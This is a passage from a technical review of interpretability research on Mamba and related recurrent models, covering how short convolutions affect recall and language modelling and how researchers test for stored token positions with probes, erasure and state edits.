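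It is unclear why training finds the substitute here but not in ordinary recall. One possible reason is that the vocabulary has 20 words instead of 8,192 items. Another is that the grammar lets a model improve its guesses about likely parents before it can retrieve anything, whereas in ordinary recall the model gains very little until it links keys to values.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the state's role over variable distances could also explain the two-layer retrieval that Bick, Xing and Gu found in pretrained models such as Falcon-Mamba. Those models have convolutions, but their gather heads collect the content of a whole answer option, which is often longer than one convolution can cover.

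Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the query-answer combinations from training to check whether the models had memorized the grammar. Attention at width 256 scored 95.62 percent on familiar combinations and 68.12 percent on new ones. Mamba also did much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and seemed to rely more on memorization than the other designs. H3 beat Mamba on new combinations at three of the five widths, despite weaker results on familiar ones. Two-layer induction therefore did not consistently generalize better than direct retrieval.

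### Limits of artificial recall tasks

A high score can come from an unintended shortcut. Arora and colleagues also tried queries about a word's rightmost sibling, the last of the words that share its parent. Nearly all the architectures scored above 80 percent, probably because the grammar's rules often determine the sibling and a word can be its own rightmost sibling. The researchers dropped these queries from the comparison.

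A model can also use a shortcut when values always appear at a fixed distance from their keys. Training only on adjacent pairs, for example, doesn't require it to learn anything more flexible. In Mamba, the step size depends on the output of the short convolution, which covers only a few tokens. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) argues that this can make a model depend on simple cues from its training data, such as the usual position of a value, when the relevant information is spread across distant tokens.

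The basic recall task also gives each key only one value, but names and variables in real text often take on new values. Koren and colleagues trained their simplified models on texts where each key appeared several times with different values and only the last value was correct. One-layer models did no better than guessing among the values, because every occurrence wrote to the same part of the state. Two-layer models could replace the old value. The simplified models have no decay, but decay in a full Mamba layer might favour the most recent value.

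Failure on an artificial task can be equally misleading. Boesch and Wee trained small recurrent models that could recall 32 pairs but fell to chance on just four pairs when a stretch of irrelevant tokens followed them. They then trained the same architecture on short stretches first and gradually lengthened them. Accuracy rose from 2.1 to 100 percent in the best case, and seven of ten runs succeeded.

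## Retraining without the convolution

A patch changes one run of a trained model and leaves the other parts' weights unchanged. Retraining without the convolution lets those parts adapt, so it can show whether they are able to replace it, as the recurrent state did in the treecall task. Retraining reveals much less about what the original model did.

### Making the comparison fair

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compares four-layer Mamba models with and without a convolution on three artificial tasks. The models "without" one have a convolution of width 1, which keeps each channel's weight for the current token but doesn't mix in earlier tokens. The comparison therefore separates the effect of mixing tokens from any benefit of the remaining weight.

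The standard fast implementation of Mamba requires a convolution width of at least 2, so using it for the full model would mean running the two models on different code. Jiang instead ran both in plain PyTorch. On one task, the full model scored 75.4 percent in this version and 77.3 percent in the fast one. Using different implementations could have distorted the comparison, since one of the effects Jiang reports is only about seven points.

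Narrowing the convolution removes 4,608 of about 879,000 parameters, or 0.52 percent, which is too few to matter much. On each task, models with and without the convolution had the same training schedule. Jiang trained four models of each kind on two of the tasks. On the third, Jiang trained eight with the convolution and four without, and compared the averages with a test that allows for unequal groups.

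Using the same training schedule for every model can still favour one design. Models without a convolution may need their own learning rate, as Okpekpe and Orvieto found for associative recall, so Jiang's might also have done better with different settings.

### Permutations, parity and bracket depth

In all three tasks, the model must give an updated answer after every token:

| Task | Answer after each token | Does token order matter? | Change in accuracy without the convolution |
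|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation composition | Arrangement of three objects after all the moves so far | Yes | -12.64 points |
| Parity | Whether the number of ones so far is odd or even | No | -6.83 points |
| Bracket depth | Opening brackets minus closing brackets | No | +4.04 points (not significant) |

Training used sequences of 40 tokens. The baseline scores are close to the accuracies Jiang reports for 120 tokens, so the changes in accuracy appear to be measured at three times the training length. Even the standard Mamba model is unreliable at that length, scoring 77.3 percent on parity, where guessing gives 50, and 48.2 percent on permutations, where guessing gives about 17. The drops in accuracy therefore show that the convolution helps an imperfect solution extend to longer sequences, but they don't establish that the tasks are impossible without it.

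The largest loss is on the only task where order matters. In this task, swapping two objects and then rotating all three gives a different arrangement from rotating first and then swapping. Jiang concludes that the convolution is most important for computations that depend on local order.

Parity doesn't fit this explanation as well, because shuffling the tokens leaves the final answer unchanged. The convolution must therefore contribute something other than order. It may let a layer compute a property of neighbouring bits, such as whether they differ, before the state accumulates the result. Bracket depth doesn't need this step because it is the difference between two counts. This second explanation is an inference, but patching individual taps could test it.

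The finding of no effect on bracket depth is also uncertain. With so few models, a four-point difference can miss significance only if the models without a convolution varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly five points. Removing the convolution could have helped or done a little harm.

Jiang presents the results as qualifying Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba performs induction through its convolution. But none of the three tasks requires looking up an earlier token, so the results don't contradict that finding. They show that the convolution isn't as important for every task as it is for recall.

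### Counting transitions in a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last few tokens. In a chain of order 1 they depend on the current token alone. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained models on sequences of zeros and ones, each generated with its own random probabilities. A model therefore has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence it is reading. For order 1, the best possible estimate that the next token is $j$ is

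$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the current token has appeared before, $n_j$ is the number of those times it was followed by $j$, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on how the experimenters drew the probabilities.

With $\beta = 1$, the sequences 0 0 1 1 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 give different probabilities that the next token is 1. In the first, one earlier 0 precedes a 0 and the other precedes a 1, so the probability is 2/4. In the second, both earlier zeros precede a 1, so the probability is 3/4. A state that only added up individual tokens would be the same for both sequences, because each contains three zeros and two ones and ends in 0.

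A convolution of width 2 solves the problem by supplying each token together with the one before it. The state can then count pairs, and when the current token is 0, the read vector selects the pairs that begin with 0. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer Mamba-2 can compute the best estimate exactly in this way. In their trained models, as expected, the decay stayed close to 1, which preserves all the counts, and the layer ignored pairs that began with a different token from the current one.

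A one-layer Mamba-2 without a convolution failed to learn the task. Its average loss was 0.11 to 0.16 above the best possible loss, and increasing the embedding width from 10 to 1,000 didn't help. A decay below 1 would have left some trace of order in the state, but training did not turn that trace into usable counts. A model with the convolution and the recurrent state but no gate or nonlinearities matched the full model. For a chain of order $k$, the convolution had to be at least $k+1$ tokens wide to cover the current token and the $k$ before it.

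With two layers, Mamba-2 solved the task without a convolution. Presumably the first layer's state carries each token one position forward, as in the construction of Sarrof and colleagues, and the second layer counts. A convolution saves a layer in transformers too. They normally need two layers for this task, but one is enough when a convolution processes the queries, keys and values.

Bondaschi and colleagues also tested sequences in which a special token marked a change to new probabilities. The model reduced its decay to nearly 0 at that token and kept it near 1 everywhere else, so it discarded the old counts and started again. The decay determined how far back the model counted, and the convolution identified which tokens were adjacent.

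### Mirrored sequences

A convolution can also make a task harder. If its taps differ, it gives different results for a sequence and its mirror image. With the taps from Danielle and Paulo's walk-through, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 produce 0.1 before the nonlinearity, and 4, 3, 2, 1 produce 0.8. This sensitivity to order helps with the Markov task, but it leaves the SSM with no simple way to recognize that one sequence is the reverse of another.

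*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* tests this directly. Each text contains five orderings of the same three numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37, and ends with one of the five in reverse. The model has to identify which ordering was reversed. Filler tokens before the reversed sequence put the five orderings beyond the reach of the stacked convolutions, so the SSM must make the match. Mamba models with two to five layers could reach 100 percent accuracy on the training texts, but on new sets of numbers they did no better than guessing, which gives about 20 percent, in nearly all settings.

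The researchers then let the SSM also receive the convolution's input directly and added position embeddings. With both changes, a two-layer Mamba solved the test cases and outperformed a two-layer transformer. The researchers attribute the original failure to the convolution, but their main comparison makes both changes at once, and they acknowledge that the embeddings play a significant role. The result shows that the SSM can match reversed sequences when it has unmixed tokens and explicit positions, but not how much the direct input contributes by itself.

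Another experiment tested whether Mamba treats a pair of instructions the same in either order. Each text contains a number followed by two instruction tokens, each of which adds a fixed amount to the number. Instruction 3 adds -2 and instruction 4 adds -8. The pair 3 4 is an exception that adds -6 instead of -10, and the pair 4 3 is left out of training. If the model combines the separate instructions, it will add -10 for 4 3. If it treats 4 3 the same as 3 4, it will add -6.

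When training started from small weights, Mamba strongly favoured -10 and carried the necessary information through the convolution. Cutting the SSM's links from the number and the instructions to later tokens hardly changed the answers, but replacing the convolution's output at those later tokens with that from a 4 3 text changed nearly all the answers to the one for 4 3. In another version, the training data did not require the model to combine the instructions separately. Mamba then reached 100 percent on new examples of 3 4 but still failed on 4 3.

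Setting every tap to 1 made a five-layer model favour the symmetric answer. This supports the claim that unequal taps cause the preference for the asymmetric answer, but the change also discards useful information about order. With equal taps, the convolution still moves content between tokens, but it adds up its inputs regardless of their order, so 3 4 and 4 3 give the same sum once both instructions are within its width.

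### The effect on language modelling

Ordinary text contains many kinds of dependency, so the average effect of removing the convolution is harder to predict. Bondaschi and colleagues found that removing it from a Mamba-2 model with 14.5 million parameters raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 27.55 to 30.68 (11 percent). Removing the decay raised it more, to 32.16. In a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters, removing the convolution raised perplexity only from 21.38 to 21.46. Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that other layers take over the convolution's role. The larger model also has more parameters, so depth may not be the only reason.

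Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, found a larger effect in a larger Mamba-2 model. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. They also tried dynamic convolutions, whose taps depend on the current token. The two versions in the table limit the number of extra parameters in different ways.

| Perplexity on held-out web text | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
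|---|---|---|
| No convolution | 20.26 | 18.93 |
| Fixed convolution | 19.30 | 18.75 |
| Dynamic, taps shared by groups of channels | 18.69 | 18.03 |
| Dynamic, taps from a low-rank projection | 18.72 | 17.95 |

Removing the fixed convolution raised perplexity by 5 percent in Mamba-2 and by 1 percent in Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay to DeltaNet. A model with nearly three times as many parameters as the 12-layer one depended more on its convolution, so size alone doesn't make the convolution redundant. The two studies used different training data and surrounding layers, and neither reports how these perplexities vary across seeds, so it's unclear why the results differ.

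These results also weaken the idea, suggested by Yang and colleagues' DeltaNet experiments, that convolutions mainly help layers without a decay. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet both have a decay, but Mamba-2 gains about five times as much from its convolution as Gated DeltaNet does.

In *2Mamba2Furious*, Mongaras and Larson (2026) added Mamba-2's parts to plain linear attention instead of removing parts from Mamba-2. Plain linear attention is a recurrent layer that sums key-value products without any decay. Mongaras and Larson's models had about 300 million parameters.

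| Added to plain linear attention | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.13 |
| Convolution of width 2 | 2.93 |
| Convolution of width 3 | 2.91 |
| Convolution of width 4 | 2.90 |
| Mamba-2's decay | 2.98 |
| Mamba-2's decay and a convolution of width 2 | 2.80 |

A convolution of width 2 gives 0.20 of the 0.23 reduction seen at width 4, so most of the benefit comes from reaching one token back. Associative recall showed a similar jump at width 2. The remaining differences between widths are small enough to be noise.

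The convolution and the decay also seem to lower the loss in mostly different ways. The convolution alone lowers it by 0.20, the decay alone by 0.15, and both together by 0.33, almost the sum of the two. With another decay formula, which Mongaras and Larson preferred, the loss was 2.88 without the convolution and 2.77 with it, so the convolution still helps, though its effect overlaps more with that of the decay.

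### What dynamic taps add

The meaning of a phrase can determine which neighbouring words belong together. Sieberling and colleagues compare "the old can opener", where "can" belongs with "opener", with "the old can swim", where "can" is a verb. A fixed convolution applies the same tap weights at the last word of both phrases. In a dynamic convolution, the tap at offset -1 still reads the previous word, but its weight can depend on whether the current word is "opener" or "swim".

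Dynamic taps lowered perplexity by about 3 percent in Mamba-2 and 4 percent in Gated DeltaNet, compared with fixed taps. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because perplexity improved by only 0.04 and 0.01 when Sieberling and colleagues gave the fixed-tap models as many parameters as the dynamic ones.

Much of the benefit may still be unrelated to neighbouring tokens. In a transformer of similar size, perplexity was 19.12 without a convolution and 18.42 with a dynamic convolution of width 1, which moves no information between positions. Width 2 lowered it to 18.17 and width 3 to 18.08, and wider filters didn't help further. About two thirds of the improvement came from rescaling each token's own channels. Sieberling and colleagues didn't report the same test for the recurrent models, so it is unclear how much of their gain comes from using nearby tokens better. The result also supports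 Jiang's choice of a width-1 model as the baseline.

### When the convolution is essential

The claim that Mamba needs its convolution is strongest for a single layer that must use pairs of adjacent tokens, as in the Markov task. A second layer can provide a substitute, but training doesn't always find it. Training found one for Markov chains and for recall over variable distances, while ordinary recall was much harder to learn without a convolution. The convolution improved accuracy on permutations and parity, but Jiang's results don't establish that it was necessary. There is no good evidence that it helps with bracket depth, and it seems to hurt performance when a model has to match reversed sequences.

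The convolution is not essential for language modelling in general. Models without it remained usable, and newer designs such as Mamba-3 leave it out. Sieberling and colleagues also tested their models on 11 standard benchmarks, mostly common-sense questions. Mamba-2 averaged 46.4 percent accuracy without a convolution and 45.8 percent with a fixed one. Gated DeltaNet averaged 46.9 and 46.8 percent, respectively.

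Such averages can hide a loss of recall, because many common-sense questions don't require a model to find a particular fact in a long text. In Yang and colleagues' DeltaNet experiments, convolutions changed perplexity only slightly but nearly tripled accuracy at extracting facts from documents. A small change in perplexity therefore doesn't show that a model can look things up without its convolution.

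## Testing whether position itself is stored

Removing a convolution shows whether a model can still link neighbouring tokens, but not whether any activation represents their positions. The convolution can carry "Anna" to the next token without recording that Anna came first in a list.

Researchers can test for stored positions in three ways. They can swap the activations of two positions and check whether the answer changes as if the tokens had changed places. They can use a probe to test whether position is available in the activations, though this doesn't show whether the model uses it. They can also erase the information that the probe used and measure what the model can no longer do.

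### Exchanging names between positions

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran an experiment close to a position swap when they edited the names in layer 39 of mamba-370m. They averaged the layer's SSM input separately for each name in each of the five name positions, so "John" as the first name had a separate average from "John" as the second.

They wrote a new name in two ways. The replace method overwrites the SSM input with the new name's average, and it worked adequately. The subtract-and-add method, which redirected the answer more than 95 percent of the time, changes the input $x$ to

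$$x' = x - m(\text{old}, p) + m(\text{new}, q)$$

Here $m(\text{name}, p)$ is the average for a name at position $p$. The experimenter edits position $p$ and takes the new name's average from position $q$. This method keeps whatever is specific to the prompt, such as the influence of the surrounding words, which may be why it works better.

When $p$ and $q$ differ, the edit tests whether position is stored. Suppose each average is the sum of a name part $n$ and a position part $s$. The edit then adds $n(\text{new}) - n(\text{old})$, which changes the name, and $s(q) - s(p)$, which gives it the wrong position. If later layers need the right position, the edit should fail more often than when $p = q$.

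For the first three names, averages from one position worked in the others. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the circuit may not store the positions of these names, or that it may store them and other parts of the model may correct for the mismatch. They leave the question to future work.

It is also possible that the model stores the positions but doesn't need them for this task. The answer is the person who isn't giving anything, wherever that person appears in the list, so a wrong position wouldn't change the answer. A question about order, such as who was named first, would be a better test.

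Stored position may not explain the poor match between the first three names and the last two, because the last two also repeat earlier names, belong to the givers, and are in the second sentence. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe the difference as one between first and second mentions, or between sentences, and in their circuit diagram, the fourth and fifth names are interchangeable. The stored vectors may therefore distinguish two groups of names rather than five positions. Prompts that introduce a new name in the second sentence would help separate the effect of the sentence from that of repetition.

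### What a probe can miss

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of attention models, lists 20 objects in random order and trains a probe to predict each object's place in the list. The random order keeps the probe from inferring position from the words. The same design would work for a recurrent model, but recurrent states create a further difficulty.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, trained probes on the final recurrent state of a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Across unrelated sentences, the state vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. On a grammaticality test, the probe put all 1,043 sentences in the larger class, though 322 belonged in the other. Probes on the layer's outputs, after the gate and output projection, did better.

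Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe received an almost constant input. But a probe on the same kind of state reached 79.0 percent accuracy on a two-way sentiment test, so the small differences between states contain usable information. Subtracting the average state and rescaling each entry might make this information easier to find.

Their method would be especially unsuitable for position. They shortened the state by averaging the 16 entries of each channel, which removes the differences between fast and slow entries that could reveal an input's age. A position probe should therefore receive the separate entries, since its failure on the averages would be weak evidence about what the state contains.

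### Deleting one direction is not enough

Suppose a probe succeeds. The usual next step is to delete the direction it uses and see whether the model gets worse at its task. If $h$ is the residual vector and $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Jiang tested whether deleting the direction removes the information by training a new probe on the edited vectors. The models had four layers and were trained on parity, permutation composition and bracket depth. For Mamba on parity, the first probe had an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one reached 0.988, so the information was still present in other directions.

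Jiang explains this with a vector that contains the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$. If a probe uses only the first entry, deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. If the model also relied on the first entry, its performance falls even though $y$ is still available. If it relied on the second, its performance stays the same even though it needs $y$. Neither result shows whether the model could do its task without $y$.

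The remedy is to repeat the deletion, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The experimenter then deletes all the collected directions from the running model at once.

Deleting dozens of directions could harm a model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also deleted random sets of the same size. The table gives the drop in task accuracy as a share of the gap between the intact model's accuracy and chance.

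| Model and task | Directions deleted (of 128) | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, parity | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46% | 0% |
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Mamba, permutations | 97 | 22.2% (16.7%) | 97% | 1% |
| Mamba-2, permutations | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98% | 2% |

Each row is an average over four trained models. The repeated deletion shows that most of the models depended on the deleted directions. Deleting a single direction had reduced performance on these two tasks by no more than 4.9 percent, which by itself would have suggested that the models barely used the information.

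The results for Mamba on parity varied widely across the four models. In one, a linear probe could easily read parity at the layer tested, and deleting 23 directions reduced the probe to chance without affecting the model's accuracy. That model could therefore work without the parity information that a linear probe could find there.

The bracket-depth results show why the random control matters. A probe could still predict depth after Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 directions, but deleting as many random directions also caused a 31 percent loss in Mamba. The comparison was clearer at 32 directions, where Mamba lost 56 percent with the probe's directions deleted and 3 percent with random ones deleted.

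The contrast between the two methods was even larger in a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, which Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Deleting one direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent. Deleting 256 of the 768 directions lowered it by 89 percent, compared with 1 percent for random directions. A new probe was still 63.5 percent accurate after the larger deletion, so the deletion was incomplete.

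### Editing the right vector

Erasure also requires the probe and the edit to use the same vector, which is easy to get wrong in Mamba. In the implementation Jiang used, a block returns its own output $o_i$ separately from the residual stream $r_i$ that it received. The stream after the block is the sum:

$$h_i = r_i + o_i$$

Saving only $r_i$ gives the stream from one block earlier. The two vectors differed by 31 percent of their length in the middle of the model and by more than 90 percent at either end. If the probe uses one vector and the deletion changes the other, the result compares two different quantities without raising an error.

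Jiang avoids this by training the probe on $h_i$. To change $h_i$ to an edited value $h_i'$, the code sets the block's output to $h_i' - r_i$, so that adding $r_i$ gives $h_i'$.

Even with the correct vector, the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the one where an edit does the most damage. In the pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, the last layer, where it reached 99.0 percent. Deleting its direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, while the same procedure at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3 points. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where a model uses information. The larger drop doesn't prove that layer 19 stores the depth, though, because a single deletion only measures how sensitive a layer is to one particular change.

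### From parity and depth to position

Jiang's precautions apply to position as much as to parity. A researcher who deletes a position direction should retrain the probe afterward, compare the damage with that from deleting random directions, and check that the probe and the edit use the same vector.

The results themselves don't carry over to token position in language models. The models in these experiments had to output parity and bracket depth, so training forced them to represent both. A language model never has to output a token's index, so it might represent the index weakly or not at all.

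Bracket depth is the closest of the three to position. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, and position in the same string is the sum of the two counts. A state that stored each count separately would therefore contain both depth and position. However, a state that stored only the difference would be enough for Jiang's task and would not reveal the position.

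Position also has many more possible values than parity. With 1,000 positions, a probe that treats each as a separate class can use up to 999 directions, more than the 768 entries in the pretrained model's residual stream. Deleting them all would destroy everything else in the stream. A probe that predicts the index as a single number would use one direction, though repeated deletion might still remove many.

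Finding that deleting position has no effect is informative only if the task depends on position. The names task doesn't depend on it, since the order of the first three names makes no difference to the answer.

Repeated deletion removes only what linear probes can find. Jiang notes that a quantity could survive in a nonlinear form, and small recurrent networks can store positions that way.

### Position as size

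In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The network reads the whole sequence before reproducing it from its final state, so that state must contain both the tokens and their positions.

The researchers first tested whether each position has its own set of directions, called a subspace. They trained a method to find those directions, replaced the contents of one subspace with those from another sequence, and checked whether the token at that position changed in the output. The replacement worked in large networks but failed completely in small ones. The hypothesis that subspaces store pairs of neighbouring tokens explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

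The small networks used the size of a token's contribution to encode its position. In a simplified version, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ standing for the vectors of three tokens, the two orders might produce

$$\text{ABC:}\quad a + 0.1\,b + 0.01\,c \qquad\qquad \text{BAC:}\quad b + 0.1\,a + 0.01\,c$$

Each token's contribution has the same direction in both cases and differs only in size. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives it back as input, and removes it from the state, so the next token's contribution becomes the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer at a time.

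To test this account, they changed the token at position $j$ by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled to suit that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The scale $s_j$ combines an exponential term with a linear one, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced exactly the intended sequence.

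| Size of the GRU's state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale depends on position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Saving space could explain the difference. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, while a separate direction for every token at every position would require $30 \times 9 = 270$, far more than a state of 64 numbers can keep fully separate.

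The bottom row shows that the scaled edit works in the largest networks, even though these have separate subspaces for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit is flexible enough to imitate that arrangement, because each entry of the state can have its own scale. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network stores position in the form the edit was designed for.

Two ordinary probes, one linear and one a small neural network, could not properly decode the whole sequence at once from the networks with 64-number states. Probes that recovered one token at a time, removing each before decoding the next, succeeded. If Mamba used such a code, a standard position probe might find nothing, and Jiang's deletion procedure would stop before removing anything.

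Csordás and colleagues think that SSMs could also learn onion representations, but did not test any. Mamba's equations suggest that a single layer would tend to learn a version in which the newest token is the largest. A GRU's gate depends on its previous state, so it can write less and less as the sequence goes on, which makes the first token the largest. Mamba's step size depends only on the current token and a few before it, so the layer can't reduce its writes in the same way unless earlier layers supply the position. Its decay instead shrinks older tokens. Having the newest token largest would suit a model that had to repeat a sequence backwards.

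### Size and direction together

In language, unlike in random tokens, some sequences are much more likely than others. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for an onion representation in an LSTM trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. The LSTM receives each word as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds) and must distinguish "gum" from "mug", which contain the same three phonemes in different orders.

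The researchers first measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank for later ones. It did not shrink in untrained networks of the same design, so the pattern came from training. But the same phoneme also changed the state in different directions depending on its position. The directions were similar at neighbouring positions and almost perpendicular at distant ones. In a pure onion representation, the direction would stay the same.

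This comparison can't separate the effect of position from that of the surrounding phonemes, so Momeni and colleagues edited the state. To turn "ant" into "ast", for example, they added the difference between the vectors for "s" and "n", multiplied entry by entry by a vector $\phi(p)$ that depends only on the position $p$. They compared three formulas for $\phi(p)$:

- Onion is the formula from Csordás and colleagues, with an exponential and a linear term.
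- Decay drops the linear term and makes every entry shrink steadily towards a constant: $\phi(p) = \mathrm{softplus}(g) \odot \sigma(\gamma)^p + b$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.
- Spiral takes the Decay vector, groups its entries into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle that grows in proportion to $p$.

Rotating $\phi(p)$ changes the direction of the edit as well as its size. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence. The first column contains edits that turn a real word into an invented one, and the second contains edits that turn an invented word into a real one.

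| Edit | To an invented word | To a real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Onion | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral | 72.3% | 92.7% |

Spiral has fewer parameters than Onion, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage. Adding the rotation to Decay raised success on invented words from 64 to 72 percent, while adding it to Onion lowered success from 65 to 62 percent. Most of the benefit came from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the sizes of neighbouring phonemes are hard to tell apart and a change in direction gives the network a second signal.

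The rotation is still an approximation. A more flexible method that didn't force $\phi(p)$ to follow a smooth curve reached 78.0 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for Spiral. When the original and intended sequences were both real words, Onion and Spiral each succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, so the choice of formula matters mainly for unusual words. Success rose to 86.6 percent when the researchers excluded invented words with three-phoneme combinations that don't occur in the training words, so some of the failures on unusual words may come from the network's preference for familiar sequences.

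An LSTM has two states, a memory cell and a hidden state that it computes from the cell. Editing only the cell worked almost as well as editing both, while editing only the hidden state never worked. This is strong evidence that this network keeps the information its later output depends on in the cell. But the result comes from one trained network with 128 units, and Momeni and colleagues caution that other sizes and designs may behave differently.

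A Mamba layer could encode a token's age in both the size and direction of its contribution without applying a rotation. Suppose a token writes 1 to two entries with decays of 0.9 and 0.5. Two tokens later, its contribution is 0.81 and 0.25. It has shrunk and turned towards the entry that decays more slowly, from an angle of 45 degrees to about 17. An edit to Mamba's state that adjusts only the overall size of a token's contribution would give it the wrong direction for its new age.

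### Reporting a position

Another way to study position is to train models to report it. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) gave models a sequence of 200 tokens followed by one of those tokens as a query. The model had to output the index of the query's earlier occurrence, and each position had its own vocabulary token. All models had about 150 to 160 million parameters and started from random weights.

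A transformer with rotary encoding learned fastest, reaching 95 percent accuracy after about 7 million examples. Hybrids of Mamba and attention layers needed about 12 million, as did a transformer without position encoding. Mamba and Mamba-2 didn't reach 95 percent within the limit of 20 million examples, even with larger states.

The SSMs first learned to answer for tokens near the beginning and end of the sequence, and only gradually for those in the middle. The transformers remained near chance for longer and then learned all positions at about the same time. Success near the end doesn't necessarily require storing absolute position, because if every sequence has 200 tokens, a model can work out the index from the token's distance to the query.

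Pantazopoulos and colleagues then examined the embeddings of the position tokens. In models with Mamba layers, tokens for neighbouring positions had similar embeddings, and in the pure SSMs the embeddings formed a spiral when plotted in two dimensions. The transformers' embeddings had no such structure, with or without rotary encoding. Nothing in the task indicates that position 57 is closer to 58 than to 150, so the models with Mamba layers must have learned this ordering from how they process the sequence.

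Both studies describe a spiral, but Momeni and colleagues edited a state that changes with each word, while Pantazopoulos and colleagues analysed the embeddings of output labels, which are the same for every sequence once training ends. Neighbouring positions have similar label embeddings, which suggests that the model's internal vectors for those positions are also similar, as one would expect from a state that changes gradually. But Pantazopoulos and colleagues didn't probe or edit the recurrent state, so their results don't show that it contains a spiral.

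Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that this neighbourhood structure may also slow learning, since the task requires exact answers. Their comparisons give only limited support for this, because the hybrids have the same structure and still learn the task, and the transformer without position encoding lacks it but needs about as many examples as the hybrids. The SSMs' difficulty could also come from having to remember 200 tokens in a fixed-size state.

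### Missing tests on pretrained models

None of these experiments directly tests for stored positions in a large pretrained SSM. The name-swap experiment used a model with 370 million parameters and a task that doesn't depend on the order of the first three names. Jiang's erasure experiment used a smaller pretrained model and different targets, and the edits to recurrent states used small GRUs and an LSTM.

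*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) provides the closest evidence at a larger scale. It trained probes on the vector at a prompt's last token. For items in the middle of the prompt, the probes' average accuracy was 2.2 to 3.4 times as high in transformers as in SSMs. This shows how an item's position affects the amount of information about it that reaches the end of the prompt. It doesn't establish that the recurrent state stores the item's position or that the model uses that position.

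Researchers could adapt experimental designs from work on entity retrieval in language models. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) uses pairs of prompts for which retrieval by position and two other mechanisms each predict a different answer, so the model's answer after an edit indicates which mechanism it used. In the experiment on layer 39, by contrast, a model that stored no positions would have given the same answer as one that stored them but ignored them.

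*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an experiment that swaps order information. Each prompt contains two entity-attribute pairs, then one of the entities as a query. At the query, the experimenter subtracts the average residual vector for queries about the first pair and adds the average for the second. If the model uses this order information, it should give the other entity's attribute. The averages come from half of the entities and the test uses the other half, so the edit can't simply insert the identity of an entity in the test prompt.

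A swap inside Mamba's state could be more precise, because the state is a sum of separate contributions. Let $v_i$ and $v_j$ be what two names originally wrote to the state, and let $D_i$ and $D_j$ be the cumulative decays since those writes. The state contains the first expression below, and the experimenter would replace it with the second:

$$D_i \odot v_i + D_j \odot v_j \;\longrightarrow\; D_j \odot v_i + D_i \odot v_j$$

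This swaps the names' ages in that layer and changes nothing else. If the model then gave the opposite answer to a question about which name came first, it would be using decay to determine their order. If the answer stayed the same, $v_i$ and $v_j$ might already encode the order, perhaps because an earlier layer had added it, or the order might reach the answer through another layer.

Such a test should also cover positions counted from points other than the start of the text. The rise in step size that Jiang and Zhang studied at the start marker also occurs at line breaks, so a count could partly reset at each new line. A probe for the index from the start of the text might then fail even if the state contained the distance from the last line break.

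## Measuring how memory changes with distance in long texts

A token's position can affect a recurrent model even if no activation represents that position, because the state may keep some parts of a text better than others. To measure this, researchers place a fact at different points in a text and record how often the model recalls it. Probes can show how much information about the fact remains in the state at the end of the text, and disabling channels or heads can show which parts of the state kept it.

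### Recall at the start and end of a list

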